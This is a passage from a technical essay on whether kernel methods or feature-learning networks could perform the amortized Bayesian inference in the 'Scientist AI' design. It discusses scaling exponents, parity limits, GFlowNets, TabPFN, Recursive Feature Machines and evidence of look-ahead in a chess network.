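The difference in slope held up when Vyas and colleagues changed the network's width or learning rate. Networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide as the original had exponents of 0.276 and 0.279. Cutting the learning rate tenfold gave 0.262, still well above the kernel's 0.213. But when they held the amount of data constant and kept widening the network, its accuracy eventually fell towards the kernel's. The advantage therefore seems to come from staying away from the infinite-width limit.

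They also tested whether a kernel could match the network if it started with good features. They trained the network on 16,000 or 64,000 images, extracted its tangent kernel, and used that kernel on datasets of different sizes. The kernel from 64,000 images was more accurate than the one from 16,000, but their exponents were only 0.103 and 0.097. When they extracted a new kernel at each dataset size, it did about as well as the network. So the network's steeper slope depended on its features continuing to improve as the data grew.

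We can't assume these exact exponents apply to an inference network, because they come from one easy task with two classes. Vyas and colleagues also compared each network only with its own kernel, so a different kernel might do better. Adlam and colleagues found that kernels for more elaborate architectures have steeper slopes, with power laws that hold across four or five orders of magnitude. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also warns against using exponents from fixed-feature models to predict those of real networks. It puts the exponent for language models at about 0.05 to 0.1, measured against model size instead of data. Small differences in slope therefore make a large difference to the model size needed. Halving the part of the loss that follows the power law takes a model about 1,000 times larger at an exponent of 0.1, and about a million times larger at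 0.05.

Later work has not settled how much kernel models can explain about the way deep networks scale. *Spectral Reach* (2026) notes that the scaling curves of deep networks resemble those kernel models predict, and calls the role of feature learning an open question. Similar curves are weak evidence that the same process produced them. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025), for example, found that enlarging the model and enlarging the dataset gave similar exponents but had opposite effects on the network's tangent kernel. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments in which fixed-feature networks followed the scaling laws that kernel theory predicts but performed worse than feature-learning networks given the same compute.

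### The cost of comparing every pair

Exact kernel regression uses a table of similarities between every pair of the n training examples, so memory grows with n². Solving the equations directly takes time proportional to n³. For Adlam and colleagues' largest dataset, which had five million images, half of the symmetric table took up about 100 terabytes.

Computing the similarities can take even more computation. Adlam and colleagues report that computing a Gaussian kernel for all of CIFAR-10 takes less than a minute on one graphics processor (GPU), while the best convolutional kernel takes about 300 hours. The convolutional kernel reduces the error from about 40% to 10%. At that speed, a GPU compares about six million pairs of images an hour. For a billion training records, the table of similarities would take more than nine million years of GPU time and about four million terabytes of storage.

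Answering questions would also be slow. An exact kernel machine compares each new question with every training example. With a billion records, this would take about 170 hours of GPU time per question at the same speed. That defeats the purpose of amortized inference, which is to make answers fast.

Several approximations reduce the cost:

- The Nyström method compares all the examples with a sample of r of them, which takes time proportional to r²n. For 1.6 million examples and a sample of 50,000, that is about a thousand times less work than an exact solution.
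- A block-diagonal approximation divides the data into groups and ignores similarities between groups.
- The conjugate gradient method keeps the whole table but improves an approximate solution step by step. Each step takes time proportional to n², and a good solution usually needs far fewer than n steps.

Adlam and colleagues used 1.6 million images to compare conjugate gradients on the full table with methods that need less computation. Those methods were clearly less accurate, even with samples or groups of 50,000. Numerical precision is another constraint. Lee and colleagues found that for kernels with the averaging step, 32-bit arithmetic starts to fail at around 10,000 examples, so larger datasets need 64-bit arithmetic.

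Engineers building a kernel-like inference network would probably avoid the table. They could take a network of ordinary size, replace it with its linear approximation around the starting weights, and train that by gradient descent. The computation would then grow in proportion to the amount of data, and an answer would take only a few times as long as an ordinary pass. But this loses some of the infinite-width kernel's accuracy. Arora and colleagues found that such approximations could lower accuracy by five points even when the task was only to tell airplanes from cars. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a linearized network with the averaging step reached only about 70% on CIFAR-10, compared with 77% for the exact kernel, because training was extremely slow to converge. A kernel-like network built this way is therefore likely to be weaker than the kernels in the published comparisons.

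### Does feature learning explain the difference?

In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) tested several measures of how much a network's features change during training. They trained networks on correct labels and on randomly shuffled ones. Shuffled labels leave nothing general to learn, so a measure of useful feature learning should distinguish the two cases, but most of the measures did not. One measure, based on changes in the tangent kernel, did distinguish them for fully connected networks on staircase-like targets. It no longer did so when the researchers multiplied the network's output by 100, although the test error hardly changed.

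This shows that a large change in features isn't necessarily useful. Networks may still need useful changes, and Göring and colleagues attribute networks' advantage over kernels to learned features. On the staircase-like targets, the network's error fell orders of magnitude below the kernel's after about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the two did about equally well up to roughly 10,000 examples. Developers of Scientist AI therefore can't judge how capable an inference network is from how much its kernel has changed.

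The kernel view has stronger support in fine-tuning. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023), Sadhika Malladi and colleagues tested it on 14 language tasks with small training sets. When the prompt turned the task into filling in a missing word, fine-tuning often behaved like regression with the pretrained model's tangent kernel. The later analysis of fine-tuning with a penalty on weight changes, described above, is consistent with this result.

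That doesn't carry over to training from scratch, since the kernel here comes from a pretrained model. The slope also hardly matters with only a few dozen fine-tuning examples. According to the kernel formula, if a network stayed in the kernel regime throughout, pretraining would change its starting output f₀ but not its measure of similarity, so experience with one task would help with another only if the old answers were already close to the new ones. If the new task had the same questions with every label reversed, pretraining would double the errors the network had to correct. An ordinary network can reuse a feature such as an eye detector whether eyes count for or against the new label.

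### Proteins, molecules and materials

Kernels do better on some scientific data. Adlam and colleagues used theirs to predict from its amino acid sequence how well each variant of a virus shell protein used in gene therapy works. The mutations were confined to a stretch of 28 amino acids. They scored predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relationship. The benchmark divides the data into training and test sets in six ways, and the kernel beat the best previously reported result on three of them.

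The kernel method's largest lead, 0.64 against 0.48, came from training only on variants with a single mutation and predicting the rest. It also led when predicting designed variants from random mutants (0.81 against 0.79) and random mutants from designed variants (0.84 against 0.75). It scored lower, 0.34 against 0.39, when predicting highly functional variants after training on poor ones. This last test is the closest to what a protein designer wants, and neither method did well on it. The earlier results date from 2021, so the three wins don't show that kernels beat today's protein models.

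The kernel had an average precision of 0.265 on a collection of about 400,000 small molecules tested for biological activity. Two simple graph networks, which pass information between bonded atoms, scored 0.202 and 0.227, but the best network at the start of 2023 scored 0.301. The only information the kernel used about the bonds was which atoms they connect. As on CIFAR-10, it scored higher than plain networks of a similar design and lower than the best networks.

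Materials science has a longer history with kernels. Simulating a material requires the energies of many arrangements of its atoms, which are slow to calculate with quantum mechanics. Gaussian approximation potentials, which Albert Bartók and colleagues introduced in 2010, estimate these energies by comparing each atom's surroundings with those in reference calculations. The measure of similarity is designed so that rotating the material or swapping identical atoms doesn't change the result. With a few thousand reference calculations for one material, these potentials can be very accurate. General-purpose potentials, which have to cover most of the periodic table and train on millions of calculations, are now mostly neural networks. Many of them have the same symmetries built in but learn the rest of the comparison from the data.

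### Choosing the next experiment

Fixed kernels remain most useful when each data point is hard to obtain. Adlam and colleagues describe Gaussian processes as the standard approach to guided experimental design, in which a model of the results so far helps pick the next experiment. A common rule scores each candidate experiment by its predicted result plus two standard deviations, so both promising and poorly understood candidates score well.

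The earlier example shows how this works. With results of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, suppose a chemist is looking for the highest value and can next try x = 0.5, 2 or 4:

| Candidate | Predicted result | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| x = 2 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 2.31 |
| x = 4 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 2.02 |

The rule picks x = 2, which is close enough to the good result at x = 1 to be promising but far enough away to be informative. Another method, Thompson sampling, draws one random function from the posterior and tries the candidate where that function is highest. Memory is not a problem at this scale, since the similarities among 200 experiments fit in about 320 kilobytes.

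Shankar and colleagues tested kernels on 90 tabular datasets with at most 5,000 rows each. The tangent kernel averaged 83.2% accuracy and a well-tuned Gaussian kernel 83.4%, so the more elaborate tangent kernel had no advantage. An earlier comparison on the same datasets found that the tangent kernel did better than random forests, a popular method for tabular data.

A fixed kernel is therefore a reasonable choice when a few hundred or a few thousand measurements describe one well-defined system and an expert can say what makes two cases similar. Scientist AI could use one without making the whole inference network kernel-like. The Scaffold's ordinary code could fit a Gaussian process to a laboratory's results and pass its predictions and standard deviations to the inference network as evidence. The inference network would have to answer questions from many fields after training on a very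 large dataset, and in that setting the experiments favour networks that learn their own features.

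## Could a kernel-like network do the inference that science needs?

In an image benchmark, a network answers the same question about every picture. Scientist AI's inference network would instead have to estimate the probability of any statement given any other statements, averaging over the theories that fit the data and over every cause not specified in the question.

Suppose it rains on 20% of nights and a sprinkler runs on 30%, independently, and either one wets the grass. The grass is then wet on 44% of mornings (1 − 0.8 × 0.7), so the probability of rain given wet grass is 0.2/0.44, or about 0.45. If we also learn that the sprinkler ran, the wet grass is no longer evidence of rain, and the probability falls back to 0.2. If we instead learn that the sprinkler didn't run, the probability rises to 1.

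With these three variables, there are at most 27 such questions. A question can be about any of the three, and it can state each of the other two as true, state it as false or leave it out. With rain, wet grass and 30 other possible causes, there are about 20 quadrillion questions. Answering just one of them, the probability of rain given wet grass, by the obvious method means adding up about a billion combinations of unstated causes.

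This case has a shortcut. If the causes are independent and any one is enough to wet the grass, the chance of dry grass is the product of the chances that each cause is absent. With 30 other causes that each have a 1% chance, that product is 0.8 × 0.99³⁰, or about 0.59, and the probability of rain given wet grass is about 0.49. No known shortcut works for every causal model, so a good inference network would have to learn many shortcuts and recognize when each applies. A kernel-like network can only approximate their results using the similarities it started with.

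### Smooth and abrupt posteriors

This works well when similar evidence should lead to similar answers, as is often the case when evidence accumulates gradually. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. Each head adds about 0.18 to the log-odds that the coin is biased, and each tail subtracts about 0.22, regardless of the other tosses. Changing one of a hundred tosses therefore changes the probability by at most about ten percentage points. The log-odds are a sum over the tosses, which is the easiest kind of target for a method with fixed features.

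In other cases, a single observation refutes a theory. A record of 1,000 white swans supports the theory that all swans are white. Changing one swan to black refutes it, although the two records match in 99.9% of their entries. If the kernel gives the records a similarity of 0.999, the network's log-odds for them typically differ by only about 0.045 before training.

Training can widen that gap, but giving a black swan a large negative weight would be enough only if a black swan had the same bearing on every theory. It has no bearing on the theory that all ravens are black, which a white raven would disprove. The network has to work out which observations would contradict each theory, and the similarity between two records doesn't determine this.

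Posteriors can also change abruptly when causes interact. In the wet-grass example, learning that the sprinkler ran changes the probability of rain only if the question also says that the grass is wet. A kernel can handle an interaction between two statements, but the resources needed grow quickly as more statements interact. The parity problem arises again, for example, with a hall light that has five switches, each of which toggles it. If you know that the light is on and learn the positions of three switches, the probability that a fourth is up is still 50%. Learning the position of the fifth makes that probability 0 or 1, and changing any single fact then reverses the answer.

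*Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) points out that the posterior for the effect of an intervention can have several peaks, because different causal graphs imply different effects. Suppose that A and B rise and fall together. If A causes B, raising A by one unit raises B by one unit, but if B causes A, raising A does nothing to B. If both theories are equally probable, the average effect is half a unit, which neither theory predicts. A Gaussian process would give a single bell curve around some central value. Scientist AI could assign 50% probability each to "B will rise by one unit" and "B will not change", and one good experiment should then move one probability close to 0 and the other close to 1.

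Averaging over theories also lets the labels affect which cases count as similar, whereas in kernel regression the labels have no effect on the similarities. Suppose a table has 1,000 yes-or-no columns, and the label copies one of them. After 20 random rows, there is only about one chance in a thousand that any wrong column still fits, so the Bayesian posterior almost certainly picks out the right one. Two rows then count as similar if they agree in that column. Kernel regression on the same 20 rows captures at most 2% of the variance on average, by the counting bound for parity with one hidden input.

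### Does unlimited synthetic data solve the problem?

In response to worries about how many examples a network needs, Bengio and colleagues say the world model can generate as many as the computing budget allows. If it simulates 1,000 mornings, about 440 will have wet grass, and it will have rained on about 200 of those. A network that learns to predict rain from wet grass will therefore output a probability of about 0.45, without anyone computing the sum over causes. They conclude that a larger network trained on more synthetic data will always do better.

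If so, a kernel-like network's poor sample efficiency would only mean more computing time. But the time needed can be impossibly long. For example, if a label depends on the parity of 10 inputs out of 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible rules. A kernel method needs about 2.4 × 10²³ examples to guarantee an error of at most 10% on every rule. Generating them at a billion a second would take about 7.5 million years. Yet about 90 random examples contain enough information to identify the rule.

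For many kernels, it wouldn't help if the world model included the theory in the question. The network would no longer have to discover the rule, but it would still have to learn to look up the ten inputs named in the theory and multiply them. This is a problem for any kernel whose similarity scores stay the same when "on" and "off" are swapped for the same inputs in both questions, such as one that counts matching inputs. Such a kernel has no built-in preference for the right way of applying theories over versions in which some inputs count in reverse. Applying the counting argument to all these versions gives the same limit as before, so the network would again need more than 10²³ examples. Its designers could build the multiplication into the kernel, but they would then have to do the same for every other kind of theory.

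An ordinary network might also fail to learn to apply ten-input theories if it saw only examples of them. But engineers control the synthetic data, so they can begin with theories that name one input, then two, and so on, creating a staircase like those described earlier. This wouldn't help a kernel-like network, because the limit for ten-input theories applies to it whatever other examples the engineers add.

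Parity is a hard case. The gap is much smaller on natural data, although the slopes in the image experiments suggest that it widens as the required accuracy rises.

Even an unlimited supply of data won't cover every question. If a question states 30 independent facts, each as likely to be true as false, the world model will simulate that exact combination about once in a billion tries. Most questions will therefore be new to the network, and it will have to generalize.

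The 2026 paper's accuracy claims don't show whether a kernel-like network could do this inference. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough training, the network's answers approach the posterior on the questions it gets in use. They then show that it becomes "epistemically cautious", meaning that it rarely gives a high probability when the posterior is not high. For example, it should rarely answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. A network that gives every statement 50% is perfectly cautious by this definition, and a kernel method does nearly that on parity. The definition is useful for safety, but a network can satisfy it without being able to do any science.

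### What Go suggests

The 2025 paper uses Go as evidence that training on synthetic data can work. AlphaGo became superhuman because it could train on games generated from the rules, and these games were more varied than those of human experts. In this case, a short world model (the rules of Go) and a lot of computation made up for a limited supply of real data.

However, AlphaGo's networks learned their own features through many layers. Many Go positions that differ at only one of the 361 points have very different values, because a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies. Before AlphaGo, the strongest programs combined tree search with hand-designed patterns and reached only strong amateur level. They used the same rules and could also generate their own games, but they ran on far less computing power. AlphaGo also used programmed search during play, so its results don't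 show what its networks could do in a single pass.

The example therefore supports the synthetic-data argument for networks that learn features. A fairer test of kernel-like networks would be to train the kernel of a Go network on the same games, but nobody seems to have done this at scale.

### Networks that infer causal graphs

Amortized inference has had some success with causal graphs, which have an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects and contain no loops. There are 25 possible graphs for three variables, 29,281 for five and about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ for ten, so scoring every graph soon becomes infeasible.

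Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, trained a generative flow network (GFlowNet) to draw graphs from the posterior. It starts with no arrows and adds one at a time. At each step, it gives a probability to every arrow that would not create a loop, and to stopping. Each graph G has a score R(G), its prior probability times the probability it gives to the data. Training tries to satisfy the following equation for every graph G and every graph G′ with one more arrow:

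R(G′) · P_B(G | G′) · P(stop | G) = R(G) · P(G′ | G) · P(stop | G′)

P_B(G | G′) is the probability of removing that arrow when working backwards, and engineers can fix it in advance. If the equation holds everywhere, the network draws each graph with probability proportional to its score, so it samples from the posterior.

With two variables, there are three graphs: no arrow, A → B and B → A. Suppose their scores are 1, 2 and 2. Once the network has added an arrow, it can only stop, so at the start the equation makes adding either arrow twice as likely as stopping. The network therefore stops with probability 0.2 and adds each arrow with probability 0.4, which are the right posterior probabilities.

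Deleu and colleagues could compute the exact posterior on small graphs, and their network approximated it accurately. Once trained, the network can draw theories for a dataset with little compute, but each new dataset requires a new training run. Scientist AI's inference network would have to answer questions about new evidence without further training.

*Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to learn the strength of each effect along with the graph, for linear relationships with normally distributed noise. In 2025, the software library *gfnx* still included a benchmark with graphs small enough to compute the posterior exactly. This fits the caveat in the 2025 Scientist AI paper that GFlowNets had so far produced only short theories in particular domains.

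Gu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Amortized Bayesian Causal Discovery of Extended Factor Graphs*, have since handled graphs with thousands of variables and report well-calibrated posteriors on simulated data. *DCD-PFN* (2026) trains a network on datasets from many synthetic causal models to estimate the posterior for a new dataset directly. The network first predicts each variable's direct causes, direct effects and the other causes of those effects, because once these are known, the remaining variables give no further information about that variable. The number of variables is no longer the main limitation, but such a graph is still a much simpler theory than a set of statements in ordinary language.

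Nobody seems to have tested whether these networks rely on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) offers a general theory of how GFlowNets learn and generalize, but doesn't address this question. Deleu and colleagues chose a neural network partly so that it could generalize to graphs not seen in training, but kernel methods can also generalize to new inputs.

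The benchmarks may also be easier for a kernel than the number of graphs suggests. With the standard scores, a graph's log-score is a sum of one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its direct causes. For ten variables, 5,120 such terms determine the scores of all 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs, and a method with fixed features could learn that many numbers. Turning the scores into probabilities for each step in building a graph is harder, because those probabilities depend on all the graphs that could follow. So the success of GFlowNets doesn't show whether causal inference needs learned features or whether a kernel would be enough.

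### Networks trained on random tables

TabPFN is probably the closest existing system to Scientist AI's inference network. It is a transformer that predicts missing entries in tables, such as whether a patient has a disease. Its developers generate random causal models, draw a table of data from each, hide some of the labels and train the network to predict them. To do this well, the network has to average over the causal models that could have produced the table. It then predicts the missing labels in a new table in a single pass, without changing its weights.

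*TabPFN* (2025), a paper for statisticians, explains the TabPFN system as approximate Bayesian inference. In its experiments, TabPFN sometimes beat LASSO, a standard method for linear relationships in which few columns matter, even on data that met LASSO's assumptions. Fixed similarities do badly on this kind of table.

The system has also grown quickly, from tables of up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns in the first version to a million rows and 6,000 columns in the latest, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Models from this family rank first on all seven benchmarks in that report. Conventional neural networks, tuned and combined for each dataset, still do better on very large tables and on data from later periods or from groups missing from the training rows, such as a new hospital. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, however, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of these networks even for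 later periods and new groups.

McCarter (2025) found in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* that the first version of TabPFN often behaved like a simple similarity method. Given one example of each class on a plane, the average of 32 predictions assigned most points the class of the nearest example. The model also failed to recognize repeating patterns, and its predictions moved closer to 50% as the number of cycles in the data increased.

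The second version of TabPFN predicted the parity function, which a smooth measure of similarity can't do. When McCarter gave it 127 of the 1,024 rows for ten inputs, it predicted other rows with more than 99% accuracy. Changing any one input reverses the label, so the rows most similar to a given row always have the opposite label. This task is easier than parity over a hidden subset of inputs, because all ten inputs matter. A fixed kernel that switches sign with each differing input would solve it from a single example, but would be useless on ordinary tables, where TabPFN does well with the same weights. TabPFN must therefore adapt its measure of similarity to the table.

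In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that the tenth of the 12 blocks of layers in the network's second version compares the new row with the labelled rows and gives the most similar ones the most weight. A simple vote with these weights was 80.4% accurate across 49 datasets, compared with 85.4% for the whole model. Making the weights equal cut accuracy from 87% to 49%, no better than always guessing the most common class.

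The last step is much like a kernel method, but the similarities come from the nine trained blocks before it. Before the last step, a simple classifier could extract little information about the classes from the network's representations. Biloš and colleagues also studied another model, TabICLv2, which compares the new row with the average of each class. When TabICLv2 predicts numbers instead of classes, none of the simple similarity rules they tried reproduced its answers.

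Learned similarity also makes better use of extra examples. *T2SPO* (2026) used TabPFN to predict how far an AI agent was from finishing an online shopping task, and compared it with averaging the most similar examples under a fixed measure. TabPFN's error was 13.5% lower with 128 examples and 35.1% lower with 512. The fixed method didn't improve with more examples, but it is cruder than kernel regression.

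Many tables don't need much computation, however. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) replaced half the transformer blocks in eight such models with a single linear map plus a constant. They measured performance by the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The median loss was at most 0.002. When they left only one block, the largest average loss among six of the models was 0.128, on a dataset called monks-2, where the label depends on whether exactly two of six attributes have their first value. So the layers that are nearly redundant on most tables matter when the label follows a logical rule like this, and scientific theories often contain such rules.

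None of these experiments fixed the network's features before training on synthetic tables. They show that TabPFN succeeds with a learned measure of similarity, but not how well a kernel-like version would do.

### Known theories and new ones

A kernel-like network can predict well enough within a known theory. For example, engineers often use Gaussian processes to interpolate between runs of a slow simulation. A kernel is less suitable when the answer depends on a long derivation.

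Proposing a theory is a different task because it can require a system to introduce a new variable and work out what would follow if it existed. Mendel, for example, explained the proportions of different peas in his garden with hereditary factors that nobody had observed. A GFlowNet can draw a causal graph that nobody has considered, but the one that Deleu and colleagues built only adds arrows between variables that the data already contain.

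Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. Each position on the map is a theory and its height is the theory's probability, but the system only learns the height of the places it visits. To generalize, it has to predict where other mountains are from the heights it has measured. A smooth kernel can predict that the ground near a known peak is high, but it has little basis for predicting a separate peak far away. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every theory that people have already proposed, which would keep it from overlooking those but wouldn't show it where to find new ones.

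In the 2026 design, the Explainer could make the proposals, but the inference network would still have to judge them. In 1915, general relativity agreed with Newton's theory on almost every observation astronomers had made. One exception was the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit, where the theories differed by 43 arcseconds per century and the observations favoured general relativity. A network that judged theories by how similar their predictions were would have rated the two about equally. To identify general relativity as the better theory, it would have had to derive the 43 arcseconds from the equations.

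## Does learning features bring hidden search with it?

Deriving a result like Mercury's 43 arcseconds takes more than a fixed measure of similarity. A network would have to change in several separate ways to go from a fixed kernel to a dangerous search, and it can undergo some of these changes without the others. The dilemma, however, depends on the assumption that a network able to derive such a result will probably acquire a hidden search too.

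Feature learning changes which cases count as similar, for example by giving weight to the four genetic variants that matter and ignoring the other 46. A multi-step algorithm uses the result of one calculation in the next. Gaussian elimination solves a system of equations this way, in a fixed series of steps, without trying out candidate solutions. Search generates candidates, evaluates them and keeps the best, like a program that tests every set of four variants. Goal-directed search ranks candidates by the effects they would have on the world, like a program that looks for the message most likely to make a customer buy.

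It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a system is searching. Suppose a program has to find the chain of command from a company's chief executive to one employee. Starting from the top, it would have to try many branches. But each employee has only one boss, so it can start with the employee and work upwards without choosing between options.

### A kernel machine that learns its features

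The clearest example of feature learning without search is the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a kernel method that learns its own measure of similarity. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, built it to imitate what they believe neural networks do when they learn features. It uses the kernel

K(x, z) = exp(−γ√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)))

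Here γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and M is a square table of numbers with one row and one column for each input. Training repeats the following steps, usually no more than ten times:

1. Fit a kernel predictor using the current M. In the first round, M gives every input the same weight.
2. At each training example, compute the predictor's gradient, which lists how much the prediction would change if each input changed slightly.
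3. Turn each gradient into a table by multiplying every pair of its entries (its outer product with itself), and average the tables. The average becomes the new M.

Suppose there are two inputs and two training examples, with gradients (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), so the prediction depends mostly on the first input. The average table has 1 and 0.04 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A difference of 1 in the first input still counts as a distance of 1, but the same difference in the second now counts as only 0.2. With γ = 1, two cases that differ only by 1 in the second input have a similarity of 0.37 in the first round and 0.82 in the next.

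After training, the predictor is still a weighted sum of similarities. Only M has changed, and it can stretch, shrink and rotate the inputs but cannot generate or compare options. An RFM isn't strictly kernel-like, because its measure of similarity depends on the training labels, but it has no more capacity for hidden search than a fixed kernel does.

On 121 tabular datasets, RFMs averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without feature learning, 82.7% for the tangent kernel and 79.4% for ordinary neural networks. Learning features removed about a tenth of the kernel's errors. The gain is modest, but people had already chosen most of the columns in these tables because they seemed relevant.

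The gain can be much larger when most of the inputs are irrelevant. In one experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 553 photographs of airplanes and trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the label. The kernel without feature learning classified 55.8% of new images correctly. After several rounds, the RFM classified all of them correctly, because the weight in M was concentrated on the star.

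If the star had been in the photographs only because of how someone collected them, the same RFM would fail on pictures without it. Learned features can therefore cause serious errors without any search. But engineers can read M to see what the predictor relies on. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the same kind of table to examine an ordinary network that detected lipstick in photographs of faces, and found that it indicated the network relied on the eyes. Giving every face the same lips lowered the network's accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2.

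### Hidden inputs and staircases

RFMs can also learn sparse parity, the rule that fixed kernels fail to learn. In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) tested RFMs with 50 inputs, using 500 examples when the parity depended on two of them, 5,000 for three and 50,000 for four. The RFMs learned all these rules in five rounds, and the right inputs stood out in M. By the counting bound, a fixed kernel with 50,000 examples could capture at most 22% of the variance of a four-input parity on average.

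This works because a kernel predictor can reveal which inputs matter with far fewer examples than it needs to predict well. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (Zhu, Davis and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with 200 inputs and the target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃. The predictor's gradients singled out the first three inputs with about 24 examples, while a fixed kernel still had a large error with 40,000.

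Zhu and colleagues analysed a variant of the RFM that gives each input a single weight and draws fresh data in every round. With d inputs and a target whose largest leap is k, the variant needs on the order of d^(k−1/2) examples. On a pure parity of k inputs, this is fewer than a fixed kernel needs by a factor of √d, or about 7 for 50 inputs. When the leap is greater than 1, ordinary networks appear to need fewer still, by another factor of √d.

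On staircases, the variant does far better than a fixed kernel. Zhu and colleagues tried x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ with 500 inputs. In the first round, the gradients revealed only x₁ and x₂. Once these had more weight, later rounds revealed x₃ and x₄, with about 270 examples per round. A fixed kernel would need on the scale of 2.6 billion examples to learn the last term, because there are about that many sets of four inputs. The variant also had a lower error than the ordinary networks in the same test. The theory assumes evenly distributed inputs, but the experiments show that much of the advantage of feature learning on such targets doesn't require a deep network.

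RFMs can even learn a task that seems to need an algorithm. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained RFMs to add two numbers modulo 61 on half of all possible pairs, and the trained models got every remaining pair right. As with grokking in neural networks, the improvement on unseen pairs came late in training.

### What RFMs leave out

An RFM has only one M for all its data. If one set of inputs matters in some cases and another set in others, M gives weight to both sets everywhere. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by dividing the data first. It fits a quick RFM to a sample, finds the direction in which that RFM's predictions vary most, and splits the data at the median along that direction. It repeats this until each group has at most about 60,000 examples, then trains a separate RFM on each group.

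For example, suppose the answer depends on three inputs when x₀ is positive and on three different ones when it isn't. A single RFM gives weight to all seven inputs. xRFM splits the data on x₀ and finds the right three inputs on each side. When xRFM predicted taxi tips, the pickup location mattered much more in one group of rides than in another.

xRFM had the lowest error of all the methods compared on a benchmark of 100 regression datasets, and it came third on 200 classification datasets. On 17 larger datasets, with up to 500,000 examples, it came first for regression and second for classification. The 300-dataset benchmark included the second version of TabPFN but not the later ones. To answer a question, xRFM makes a few yes-or-no comparisons (four for 500,000 examples) and then computes one weighted sum. It is therefore possible to be competitive on ordinary tables with learned features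 and no hidden search.

This design would fail on some questions that Scientist AI's inference network would have to answer. In the earlier example, each question includes a theory that names ten of 1,000 inputs. Every input matters in some questions, so the averaged gradients give all 1,000 about the same weight, and the learned similarity is hardly better than the one the RFM started with. Splitting the data doesn't help much, because there are far too many possible sets of ten inputs.

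RFMs also can't build features out of other features. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that RFMs learn only features of the raw input, corresponding to the first layer of a deep network. An RFM can learn that two variants matter, but it can't define their product as a new quantity and then look for rules that use it. Deriving the consequences of a theory takes many such intermediate results.

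Engineers could instead apply an RFM to a language model's internal representations, which already contain many intermediate quantities. Researchers have done this to monitor language models. But the RFM would then inherit any search in the language model. So RFMs show that feature learning alone needn't bring search with it, but they don't replace a network that can carry out long derivations.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

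The best-documented evidence of planning in deep networks comes from chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with a programmed search, but the researchers studied the network alone. It has 109 million weights and proposes a move in one pass through 15 layers.

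The researchers began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker version of it did not, which were likely to require thinking ahead. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent captures it, and the player then gives checkmate. They wanted to know whether the network used information about the player's later move when it chose the first one.

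The network keeps a separate list of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the numbers for one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues altered each puzzle slightly, for instance by moving one piece, so that the network's preferred move changed a great deal but the weaker network's hardly changed. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced its numbers for a single square with those from the altered puzzle.

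In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square where the player's second move would land cut the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. The researchers made the same replacement on 61 other squares, which were all the rest except the altered square and the one where the first move lands. Even the most influential of these in each puzzle cut the log-odds by only 0.55, enough to lower the probability from 50% to 37%.

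The researchers also found one way this information reaches the first move. An attention head in the twelfth layer often passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the first. Setting that one connection, out of about 1.5 million, to zero cut the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. The researchers stopped the heads that matched the piece making the later move, such as the rook heads for a rook move, from passing on information about where it would land. This cut the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles.

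Finally, they trained a simple classifier to read the player's second move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they used a copy of the network with random weights.

Together, these experiments are strong evidence of a multi-step algorithm, because the network works out a later move and uses it to choose an earlier one. They don't establish search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. They also selected puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move.

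Later work on the same network comes closer to showing search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that in some positions it works with several possible sequences of moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which the solution appears in the middle layers but is lost by the final one. It attributes this to learned priors, the network's general tendencies to favor certain moves, which can override the result of looking ahead.

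The network's developers trained it by supervised learning, and every training target was the result of a programmed tree search that used an earlier network. A network that looks ahead should match such targets better than one that doesn't, so this training matters for the comparison with Scientist AI.

### Plans in a puzzle agent and a language model

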